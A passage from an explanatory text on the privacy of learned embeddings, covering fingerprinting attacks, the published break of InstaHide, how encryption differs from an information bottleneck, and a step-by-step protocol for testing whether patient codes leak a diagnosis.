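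The attack becomes much stronger if the same encodings support many tasks. The attacker trains one classifier per task and combines their answers into a fingerprint of each encoded example. Twenty independent yes-or-no tasks, each predicted perfectly, give 2²⁰ fingerprints, enough to tell about a million examples apart. An encoding made for a single task can avoid this attack. For example, replacing each picture with its correct label is accurate and hides everything else, but whoever makes the encoding must already know the labels. General-purpose embeddings are more exposed to the attack because people value them for supporting many tasks.

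These theorems concern distinguishing examples, not rebuilding them, so a scheme could still resist reconstruction. InstaHide, which won second place for a Bell Labs Prize, did not. It blends two private images with several public ones and flips the sign of each pixel at random. Carlini and colleagues broke it in three steps:

1. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the effect of the sign flips.
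2. They trained a network to recognize when two encodings contain the same private image, and grouped the encodings accordingly.
3. They solved a system of noisy linear equations for the images in each group.

An attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images from the 5,000 encodings in a public challenge. Blending more images into each encoding made the attack stronger.

### How encryption differs

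Encrypted data still contain all the original information, like the RSA message in the discussion of usable information. Their protection depends on how long it takes to decrypt them without the key.

In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) encrypt the text and embeddings in a searchable document store with AES, a standard cipher, and prove indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. In the test that defines this property, an attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one and has to say which it is. The attacker may also ask for encryptions of other messages. If the cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe, no attacker with feasible computing power does noticeably better than guessing at random.

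The claim covers every efficient algorithm and assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key. The secret multiplier that defeated Vec2Text does not meet this standard because an attacker can easily work it out.

A secure bottleneck is harder to build than a cipher, because the recipient must be able to use the representation without being able to read it. The system of Zhou and colleagues isn't designed to meet this requirement. When an authorized user sends a query, it decrypts that user's whole private collection and then searches the decrypted embeddings. A thief who copies the stored data gets nothing useful. An intruder who controls the running server could see the decrypted embeddings, unless the special hardware used to protect the keys also protects the search.

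### Testing a claimed bottleneck

Suppose a hospital stores a 256-bit code for each patient's notes, and the supplier claims that the codes hide whether a patient has diabetes. A tester could check the claim as follows.

1. **Write down the claim.** The tester names the secret, the patients it concerns and what the attacker holds, such as the codes, the encoder's weights and labelled notes from another hospital. The supplier states which of the five claims it is making. Evidence that nobody can rebuild the notes doesn't count as evidence about diabetes.
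2. **Set the baseline.** The baseline is normally the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. If the codes are supposed to preserve age or medication, it is the accuracy of the best guess from those facts.
3. **Look for other paths.** The tester lists everything the attacker would receive, including the positions of active entries, the lengths of vectors, residuals, cached hidden states and copies of the original embeddings.
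4. **Compare matched inputs.** The tester takes real notes, changes only the passages that indicate diabetes, and encodes both versions. If the design forces both versions to the same code, the code protects that pair against every attacker. If the codes differ, someone who knows the rest of the note can encode both versions and see which one matches.
5. **Check that the attack works.** The tester runs it on the unprotected embeddings and on a copy scrambled by a known reversible transformation. An attack that fails there is too weak to test anything. The tester also assigns the codes to the wrong patients, which should bring the score down to the baseline.
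6. **Attack the defence itself.** The tester undoes every reversible step, looks up codebook entries and trains several kinds of predictor on the finished codes. The amount of training data should keep growing until the scores stop rising.
7. **Measure on new patients.** The tester chooses all settings on separate data and reports the uncertainty. With 10,000 test patients, half of them diabetic, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the test could miss a leak of one point. The tester also reports accuracy for the patients about whom the attacker is most confident.
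8. **Try to bring deleted knowledge back.** If the claim concerns a model that has unlearned something, the tester rounds its weights and trains it briefly on a few relevant examples. A model that never saw the material, given the same treatment, shows how much of the recovery comes from the new examples.
9. **Report both sides of the estimate.** The highest score of any attack is a lower limit on the leak. An upper limit needs a proof, and the tester checks its assumptions against the real system, including the amount of noise and the distribution of patients. The report gives the accuracy of the hospital's own task at the same settings. If the supplier has no proof, the strongest claim it can make is that these retrained attacks failed.
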